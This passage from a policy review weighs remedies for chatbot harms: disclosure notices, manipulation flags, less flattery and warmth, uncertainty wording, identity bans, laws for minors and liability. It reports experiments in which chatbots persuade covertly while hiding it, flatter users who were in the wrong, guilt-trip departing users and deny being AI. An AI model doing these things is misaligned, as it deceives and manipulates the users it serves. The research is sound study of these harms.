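The main outcomes should be loneliness, emotional dependence, mood shortly after each reminder, time spent with other people, and whether users switch to another app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides measures of attachment, such as wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. It also cautions that growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign, so a fall in attachment alone shouldn't count as success. Researchers would also need to ask why people felt bad. In *Regulating Attachment*, a companion user who blogs as consciousartifact objects that a questionnaire for an OpenAI-funded study asks about guilt and anxiety without distinguishing whether they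 come from the relationship or from other people's contempt for it. The blogger urges people with companions to stay away from that study. If many also avoided a study of reminders, its sample would lack the most attached users.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which assigned 183 people to Replika or word games for three weeks, shows that randomized experiments with companion chatbots are feasible. A trial of reminders would have to be longer, perhaps three months, to detect whether users get used to them, and much larger. With 183 people in two groups, researchers could not rule out effects of up to about *d* = 0.24, even if the groups' averages were identical. To have a 90% chance of ruling out effects of 0.15 when the reminder does nothing, they would need about 960 people per group. Measuring everyone at the start as well could roughly halve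 that number.

The researchers should screen out people in crisis, stop the messages when a conversation turns to self-harm, and have trained staff ready to intervene. An independent board should see the results as they arrive and be able to stop the study early for any group. Participants must be able to leave the study without losing their companion. Laestadius doubts that researchers could imitate an emotional crisis in a laboratory or that an ethics committee would readily approve the attempt. She wants the companies, which hold the relevant data, to open it to researchers and commit to publishing whatever they find.

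Even this trial would be too small to show whether reminders affect the risk of suicide. If one user in 1,000 had a suicidal crisis within three months and reminders doubled the rate, a group of 960 would see about two cases instead of one. Detecting such a difference would require records from a very large number of users. Comparing states before and after their laws take effect would not be enough, because Tobey and colleagues report that all twelve also require protocols for responding to suicidal users, which might explain any change. An operator could avoid this problem by introducing reminders for a random half of its adult users in a state that does not yet require them.

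## Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

Reminding users of a companion chatbot that it is an AI tells them something they already know. They are much less likely to know what a company has instructed the chatbot to achieve, because a chatbot told to sell can sound exactly like one told only to answer questions. In the British campaign experiment, nearly everyone could tell without a label that they were talking to an AI, yet a notice disclosing the chatbot's intent halved its effect on their opinions. That was one experiment with one kind of chatbot, so it matters whether research on advertising and manipulation supports this result.

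### Why an aim can be news

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this persuasion knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. For example, "This one really suits you" is a compliment when it comes from a friend, but a customer who hears it from a sales assistant on commission will probably treat it as part of the sale because she knows what the assistant stands to gain.

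Users can apply what they know about how sellers persuade only if something prompts them to. In a shop, the till and the name badge are enough. A chat window has few such clues, and telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't add one, so they need a notice of what the chatbot is trying to do.

### Labels on sponsored content

The model has inspired a great deal of research on advertising (Isaac and Calder, *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, 2025). The most relevant studies are on sponsored content, which is paid promotion that looks like ordinary content, such as a blogger's praise for a product the maker supplied free. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 473 effects from 61 papers. Labelling content as sponsored increased persuasion knowledge and resistance. It also made people find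 the content less credible and think less of the brand, but had no significant effect on whether they intended to buy or otherwise favour the brand.

Eisend and colleagues also separated two kinds of persuasion knowledge: recognising that something is an advertisement and understanding that it is meant to persuade. In their statistical model, recognition was linked to better memory of the brand but not to a change in people's opinion of it, while understanding the intent was linked to a change in opinion but not to memory. The model rests on correlations, so it can't prove what caused what. But it suggests that a notice should state what the chatbot is trying to do, because a label that says only "Ad" may mostly make the brand more memorable.

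People also have to notice the label. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, a review of 21 studies by Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, found that awareness of advertising labels was rather low, although people who did notice them recognised the persuasion.

### Advertising inside the conversation

A chatbot company can leave an answer unchanged and add the advertisement as a separate component. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot replies, cites OpenAI and Perplexity for this approach. A "Sponsored" label on that component can then cover everything the advertiser paid for. Labelling is much harder if the company instructs the chatbot to sell, because the instruction affects the whole conversation.

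*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive either the book or a dollar. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

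| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, so it was close to an intent notice. Together, the warning and the labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so persuasion added about 41 points and disclosure removed perhaps six of them. Given the standard errors, the true reduction could be about 12 points, or there could be none. The comparison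 is also weaker because the researchers ran the group with labels two weeks after the group without them.

Two details help explain the weak result. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them briefly and flatly, and a label on the promoted book can't reveal either tactic to a customer. The chatbot also occasionally used the warning as a selling point by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

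Participants may also have had little reason to resist. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so on average these were no worse than the others, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the label. In the campaign experiment, people had their own opinions to defend, and the notice described the chatbot's instructions and method. Both differences could matter, but these experiments can't separate their effects. They do show that disclosing a commercial aim doesn't always halve a chatbot's influence.

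A warning is more useful to people who can act on it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier test in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. In its own tests, the most effective short prompt from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. An intent notice could include such a prompt, although the tests measured what models recommended, not what people bought.

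### Flagging manipulation as it happens

The best result for any kind of disclosure comes from a system that named the chatbot's tactics while the chatbot was using them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) recruited 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might steer them towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

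Participants first rated how far they believed eight statements, from 0 to 100. The researchers then offered them topics on which their belief and confidence were low, and they chose one to discuss for seven to ten messages. The 250 people in the control group saw an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used DISARM, which worked as follows:

1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned that it could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the display.
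2. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
3. Anyone who clicked on the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve.
4. A summary, styled like a nutrition label, counted the tactics and aims across the whole conversation.

An earlier version also kept a detailed list open beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried it found the list overwhelming and rarely used it. They preferred tags attached to the messages. One of them said they had already sensed that the chatbot was pushing but "didn't know how."

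The control group moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and the DISARM group moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), so the flags removed between about half and all of the movement. People who saw the flags also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (3.5 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale) and were less inclined to follow its advice.

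The 78% figure is rougher than the 12-point difference. The researchers chose topics that participants had initially rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, so some of the change in both groups may not have come from the chatbot. Participants could also see that the researchers had labeled the chatbot manipulative on the display, which may have made some reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.

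Most people did not confront the chatbot after the warning. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and argued with its advice in 28%, while 40% of messages showed no resistance. So the flags seem to have protected people mainly by changing how they read the replies. Smith and colleagues tested the warning, tags, explanations and summary as a package, so they can't tell which part had the effect.

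### How often would real flags be wrong?

DISARM's flags were accurate because the researchers built the chatbot, which planned each tactic before writing a reply, and DISARM displayed that plan. A browser extension or a regulator would have only the text of the replies to work from.

Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulative tactics from the text of replies but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies independently and agreed only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. Better detectors may be possible, but if people who study manipulation can't agree on which replies are manipulative, a company can't know which ones a law would require it to flag.

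If a chatbot is rarely manipulative, most of the flags from even a good manipulation detector would be false. Suppose one reply in 100 is manipulative, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest replies. In 1,000 replies, it would flag nine of the ten manipulative ones and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so roughly five in six flags would be false. Users would either learn to ignore the flags or reject a lot of good advice.

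The DISARM experiment can't show whether flags help people recognize manipulation or just make them distrust advice in general, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. A fairer test would also give some people an honest chatbot, with flags that are sometimes wrong, and measure how much good advice they reject.

Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the experience of talking to a manipulative chatbot, but they asked the question only after telling everyone about the manipulation, so the explanation itself could have lowered trust, even among people who hadn't noticed it. Belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the flags. That would be harmful if they went on to distrust assistants that had no hidden aim.

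### People can see persuasion and still be persuaded

If knowing a chatbot's aim removed its influence, an openly persuasive chatbot should barely change anyone's views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide a check on this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight more weeks.

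In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, each person in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about one and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. People in the open conversation almost certainly noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to do so than the comparison group rated a chatbot that talked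 about autumn.

So people can recognise persuasion and still change their minds a good deal, as they did after reading the intent notice in the campaign experiment. This doesn't show that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive. The open chatbot argued its case plainly, but Velez and colleagues don't report that users were told its aim beforehand. The two groups also heard very different amounts of argument. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so. When it did, the sentences naming the policy came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

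An earlier test on the same platform suggests that the amount of argument mattered more than the secrecy. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, it had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The hidden instructions moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the effect had shrunk to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant.

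Intent notices therefore seem most useful when the conversation is about the thing the operator wants to influence, as with a shop's assistant or a campaign's chatbot. A passing remark about a product or candidate in a chat about holiday plans influences users much less.

### What a rule would have to settle

A notice telling users what a chatbot is trying to do could help them even if they don't read it, because a company that finds the notice embarrassing can remove the instruction it describes. Manufacturers removed trans fat once they had to label it, but no one has shown that chatbot companies would respond in the same way.

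The EU already requires something similar for political advertising. Under Regulation 2024/900, a political advertisement must carry a label identifying it as political, with the sponsor's name and any election, referendum or law-making process it concerns. The label must also lead to a fuller notice with details such as the amount paid. The sponsor supplies the information and the publisher displays it. A chatbot rule could likewise require an advertiser to tell the operator what it has paid for, and the operator to tell the user.

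The European Commission's view that AI agents should disclose whom they act for is another partial model. The Commission suggests that agents could prove this with digital credentials, and that they should identify themselves again to the people instructing them at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation. Disclosing whom it acts for is nearly enough when an agent phones a restaurant to book a table for Maria. But a customer using a shop's chatbot learns almost nothing from that disclosure, because she already knows whose chatbot it is and needs to know what the shop has instructed it to sell.

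The operator would have to write the notice, since it writes the chatbot's instructions. Without a rule, it would probably write something vague, such as "We help you find products you'll love." A rule could require it to disclose any instruction to favour a product, company, opinion or action for reasons other than the user's request. For example, a notice could read "NorthBank has instructed this assistant to suggest a loan when you mention debt." The operator would not need to disclose an instruction to keep answers short. Companies may object that their instructions are trade secrets, but users need to know only the aim of an instruction, and the company can show the exact wording to an auditor in confidence.

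An auditor would need to compare the notice with both the chatbot's instructions and its behaviour. Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits of both. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion without seeing the instructions, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. That is right in principle, but their own chatbot would have been hard to detect. It mentioned basic income in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, so an auditor would need about 87 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. The chatbot also argued against each user's existing view, so an auditor who pooled the answers would have found arguments on both sides. An auditor would have to pose as users with known opinions and ask directly about likely subjects.

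General assistants are harder to write notices for because they have no single aim. A notice that an assistant "aims to be helpful" is useless, and a list of every commercial arrangement would be as unreadable as a software licence. It makes more sense to require a notice only when an arrangement affects the answer. If an airline has paid to be favoured, the notice belongs next to the flight recommendation. Users would then tend to assume that an answer without a notice is impartial, so the penalty for omitting a required notice would have to be severe enough to make that assumption reliable.

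A chatbot can have aims that nobody instructed it to pursue. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the chatbot may learn to flatter people. Its operator could still truthfully say it never instructed the chatbot to do this. Smith and colleagues mention this kind of training as one source of manipulation that users would find especially hard to recognise.

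For such tendencies, a law could require test results instead of a statement of intent. A disclosure might read, "In tests, this chatbot took the user's side in 60 of 100 disputes where independent judges thought the user was wrong." Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings that a chatbot might flatter people and found no reliable effect on influence, but those warnings didn't include how often it did so. A figure would at least let users compare chatbots. It would also give the developer a reason to lower it, even if most users never looked at it.

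## Changing the chatbot instead of informing the user

A developer can lower a figure like that only by changing how the chatbot behaves, which would also help users who never see the figure. The bookshop experiment suggests that such changes can have a much larger effect than a notice. The warning and labels cut sponsored choices by an estimated six percentage points. Dropping the instruction to persuade would have cut them by about 34 points, judging by the chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first.

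A shop could delete that instruction in a minute, but it would lose the extra sales. Many of the other remedies that don't depend on a notice are also easy to build, but the company that would have to build them would often earn less.

### Less flattery

Researchers have tested both a warning about flattery and a chatbot that doesn't flatter, using nearly the same task. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of them.

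They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Judging from the confidence intervals, the effect sizes were roughly 0.6 and 0.25. In the experiment with warning banners about flattery, no banner changed either outcome by as much as 0.1.

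This comparison somewhat favors the design change, because the alternative chatbot disapproved of the user instead of staying neutral. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody checked who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel sure of themselves. But the effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had judged them to be wrong.

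People like being flattered, which is an obstacle to making chatbots less flattering. Participants rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that competition will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require behavioural audits before release. Bad publicity can sometimes lead a company to change its chatbot, as in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

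A chatbot that disagrees by default would be no better. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to leave a violent husband doesn't need to hear his side. An audit should therefore check whether a chatbot's approval depends on what the user did, not just how often it approves.

### Less warmth

A chatbot's warmth could mislead users by making its answers worse or by making users less critical of them. The evidence for the first is stronger. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had a model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

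| Questions put to the models | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 7.4 |
| With a remark that the user is sad | 11.9 |
| With a remark that the user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| With a wrong belief that the user holds | 11 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so an extra seven points is a large increase. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average in the paper's results. When the researchers trained three of the models on curt versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so retraining alone does not explain the errors. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not detect the problem, so an auditor would have to test how a chatbot answers someone who is upset.

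The models tested were older, the largest being GPT-4o, and companies may now have better ways to make a chatbot friendly. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, reduced accuracy by a smaller amount and less consistently. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who are kind and still disagree, such as skilled therapists. If that works, users could have a chatbot that is both pleasant and accurate.

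Evidence that warmth makes users less critical is mixed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. People agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. But in the flood-barrier study, Yazan and colleagues found that warmth on its own made a chatbot less persuasive. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined disputes, tone made no detectable difference to people's judgements, so making a flattering chatbot sound like a machine does not make it harmless.

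### Fewer human-like cues

Human names, invented life stories and typing errors mainly affect whether people know what they are talking to. In the Turing tests, people mistook GPT-4.5 for a human about half as often when it was not given a human persona.

The case for removing these cues is weaker when users already know they are talking to an AI. In the 2025 study that included a trust game for points, human-like design made people in ten countries see a chatbot as more human, but it did not consistently make them trust it more. People who want a character to talk to would lose the most. Some of them grieve when an update changes a companion's personality, so suddenly making an existing companion sound like a machine could hurt the users the operator meant to protect. A new product could leave the cues out from the start without that risk.

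### Honest uncertainty

A chatbot that sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong gives users a reason to doubt some answers more than others, which a general notice cannot do. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a user answers for herself whenever it sounds unsure, getting half of those right. If it sounds unsure on 20 answers and 12 of them are wrong, she ends up with 82 correct, two more than if she had accepted every answer. If it sounds unsure on 20 answers at random, she ends up with 74 on average.

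Kim and colleagues tested such wording in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). In the study, 404 people answered medical questions, most with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Yazan and colleagues point out that participants who used the AI still did worse overall than those who had no AI.

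The main objection is that a chatbot has to detect when it is likely to be wrong. A company that fears lawsuits might also make its chatbot hedge on everything, and users would then learn as little from the hedging as they do from a permanent disclaimer.

### Help at the moment of decision

Another approach is to slow users down without changing the AI's answer. Designers can make users wait before the answer appears, or ask them to work through the problem first so that they have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

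Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions from a simulated AI than people who saw the suggestions with an ordinary explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater among people who enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital can require its staff to use such a design when they read scans. A general chatbot that required users to attempt every question first would lose them to one that didn't, so the design probably makes sense only for a few risky kinds of question, such as drug doses.

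Links to sources would let users check an answer without having to find the evidence themselves, but chatbots appeal to authority more often than they provide links. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers that users replied to invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. Saved conversations may omit some links that users saw, so the true gap could be smaller. Biswas and Lin also cite evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they do little to support the claim.

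People who can check a chatbot's answers don't always do so. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* could open any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Some checked every answer and others never did, and this depended more on how far they already trusted chatbots than on the answers. People who consulted another AI got more questions right, but people who used ordinary web search did not. The questions were obscure, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror, and participants earned ten pence for each, so few had much reason to check thoroughly. Still, people who would have checked anyway will probably be the main users of a "Check this answer" button.

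Feedback on the advice may have a larger effect. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who saw the correct answer after each conversation soon learned to ignore an unreliable adviser. A chatbot for arithmetic or grammar practice could show users the correct answer too, but one that advises on a quarrel or a pension can't, because nobody knows the correct answer yet.

### A short lesson on AI

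Schools and employers could teach people how chatbots fail, so that they doubt wrong answers unprompted. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a brief lesson of this kind in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. High-school students solved math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it.

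Students accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the lesson did not significantly reduce this. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct suggestions. The lesson therefore made students trust the chatbot less in general without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The two texts gave readers different information, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a brief warning roughly halved the change in people's political views. Readers of the political warning learned that someone may have set up a chatbot to persuade them, and they could apply that to everything it argued. A student who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes still needs to know some mathematics to decide whether a particular answer is wrong.

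A longer course might do better. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But in the flood-barrier study, people who rated their own AI knowledge highly followed the chatbot more often. Neither study assigned people to training, and people don't judge their own knowledge very well, so the best guess is that some kinds of knowledge help but confidence alone doesn't.

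### Bans on false identities

The simplest legal duty is to stop chatbots from lying about what they are. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) protects every user of a companion chatbot in this way. According to Tobey and colleagues, several other states give this protection only to minors.

The romance-baiting research shows the need for a ban on chatbots claiming to be human, since three commercial models playing a human persona never admitted to being an AI. The ban would also have applied to a chatbot like "Big sis Billie", which claimed to be real despite the AI label on the screen. It would burden honest companies very little. Its main weakness is that criminals will ignore it. It could also prohibit a chatbot from staying in character when a user knowingly asks it to play a human detective and then, as part of the game, asks whether the detective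 is human. Regulators could allow the fiction as long as the chatbot drops it when the user sincerely wants to know, though the chatbot may not always be able to tell whether the question is sincere.

Other laws target false credentials. Several of the companion-chatbot laws and at least eight other state laws prohibit operators from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends the ban to doctors, dietitians and lawyers. The experiments support these bans. People rated AI-written financial advice noticeably higher when it was wrongly credited to a planner or a forum, and ChatGPT was more persuasive when presented as an expert than as a member of the public. But a chatbot that is no longer presented as a doctor can still write as confidently as one, so the bans remove only part of the unearned trust.

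Illinois has gone further than banning false credentials. According to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, it banned AI systems from communicating therapeutically with clients in therapy settings. That protects people from bad automated therapy, but it also rules out good automated therapy for those who can't get an appointment with a human. A ban only on false credentials would still allow them to use it.

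### Limits on features for minors

Two of the newer state laws regulate how chatbots keep young users engaged. From January 2027, Washington will require operators to take reasonable measures against a list of manipulative techniques when they know a user is a minor or aim the chatbot at minors. These techniques include prompting the child to come back for emotional support, acting hurt when the child wants to leave, encouraging the child to keep secrets from parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

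There is good evidence that one of these techniques works. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the chatbot often tried to make users feel guilty, acted needy or hinted that they would miss something. In experiments with adults, such replies kept people in the conversation far longer, out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Users seem to have little to lose if these replies disappeared, and there is no obvious reason to protect only children from them.

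New York's law of October 2026 covers more. Chatbots may not tell users under 18 that they are human, alive or have human emotions. They may not imply a personal relationship, flatter, offer personal opinions, or ask about the user's feelings unless the user has raised them. They may not use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Other provisions cover self-harm, secrecy, sexual content and putting engagement ahead of safety. The law applies to any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, except for customer service and other narrow tools. New York State Senate records show penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

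Read literally, the law would ban some useful chatbot behavior. A 15-year-old could not interview a chatbot playing Napoleon for her history homework, because Napoleon was human. If she mentioned a peanut allergy on Monday, the chatbot could not consider it when suggesting a recipe on Wednesday. Nor could it consider that she had talked about suicide the day before. The attorney general can issue rules and may well use them to avoid such results, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

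California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, relies more on procedure, such as risk assessments and audits. Eichen and Leong add that operators that admit children must keep the chatbot's long-term memory and push notifications off by default, and must alert a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line if they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* describes limits on advertising and data use, and settings that only a parent can change. A default is less restrictive than a ban, because a family that wants the chatbot to remember an allergy can switch memory on.

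A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but called the bill "an important step in the right direction" in its letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). Procedural requirements also have a weakness, because a company can complete a risk assessment, pass an audit of its paperwork and still release a chatbot that children find hard to stop using, unless the auditor also tests how the chatbot behaves.

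### Liability for harm

Legislators can't list every harmful feature in advance. Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no statute names, because the company has to pay for the harm its chatbot causes. It also lets the company choose the cheapest way to prevent that harm.

Washington treats any breach of its chatbot law as an unfair or deceptive practice under its consumer protection act, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can sue. States are also using older laws. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* mentions a suit by Kentucky's attorney general, reportedly the first by a state against a companion-chatbot company.

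Proving what caused the harm is difficult, particularly after a suicide, because the person may have been in distress before opening the app. Lawsuits also take years, and a company afraid of them may make its chatbot end the conversation whenever someone mentions despair, which protects the company better than the user. Liability would be safer for users if courts compared the chatbot with a reasonable alternative design and did not treat every conversation about suicide as a breach.

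### Speech, age checks and lost benefits

American companies will probably argue that some of these laws violate freedom of speech. The US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, and a ban on expressing opinions to teenagers looks at least as vulnerable to a legal challenge. In a preliminary ruling in the Character.AI case in May 2025, one federal judge said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and let product-liability claims go ahead. Bans on false claims to be human or a doctor are easier to defend, since states have long been able to punish commercial deception.

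Rules that protect only children also require operators to find out who is a child. In New York, an operator may offer the restricted features only to people it has determined to be adults, and it can't rely on users simply stating their age. It must offer more than one way to verify age, including at least one that does not require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and must delete the data afterwards. California's proposed rules allow facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age.

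Any age check makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users are under 18 and the check misclassifies 5% of each group. Five children would get the adult version and 45 adults would get the children's version, so about a third of those treated as children would be adults. Some people would also stop confiding in a companion chatbot after having to show a passport to use it.

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025 because he feared it would in effect ban minors from using these products. Operators could respond to New York's law by excluding minors themselves. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that they have little time to prepare before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Excluding everyone under 18 may also be cheaper than building a second chatbot. That would end the manipulation of teenagers on those services,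 but teenagers would also lose homework help and a private place to ask embarrassing questions.

There is no evidence yet on the effects of these laws. Washington's and New York's rules start in January 2027, and most of California's new duties start in July. Researchers could test the effect of New York's age limit by comparing users just under 18, who will lose some features, with users just over 18, who will keep them. If the two groups differ in loneliness, sleep or time spent on the app after January but didn't before, the law is the most likely reason.

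### Which remedy fits which problem

| Remedy | Problem it fits | Best evidence so far | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on claiming to be human | Mistaken identity | Models with a human persona never admitted to being AI | Criminals ignore it |
| Fewer human-like cues | Mistaken identity, possibly dependence | Without a persona, GPT-4.5 passed as human half as often | Companion users lose a character they want |
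| Ban on posing as a professional | Mistaken identity, overreliance | False credit to a planner or forum raised ratings of AI advice | A confident tone remains |
| No instruction to sell | Hidden aims | 27% chose a sponsored book, against 61% with the instruction | Lost sales |
| Less flattery | Overreliance | People felt about one point less in the right on a seven-point scale | Users prefer flattery |
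| Less warmth in training | Overreliance | Warmth training added about seven points to error rates | Users may want warmth, and better training might keep both |
| Honest uncertainty | Overreliance | First-person hedges improved medical answers | The chatbot must know when it may be wrong |
| A pause or a first answer from the user | Overreliance | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions | People dislike it |
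| Links and prompts to check | Overreliance | Mixed | Many people never check |
| A short lesson on AI | Overreliance, in theory | No significant fall in wrong answers accepted | More good advice ignored |
| Limits on features for minors | Dependence | Guilt-inducing farewells prolong use; the laws are untested | Age checks, lost benefits and disputes over speech |
| Liability for harm | All four, where someone can prove harm | None yet for chatbots | Slow, and may make chatbots too cautious |
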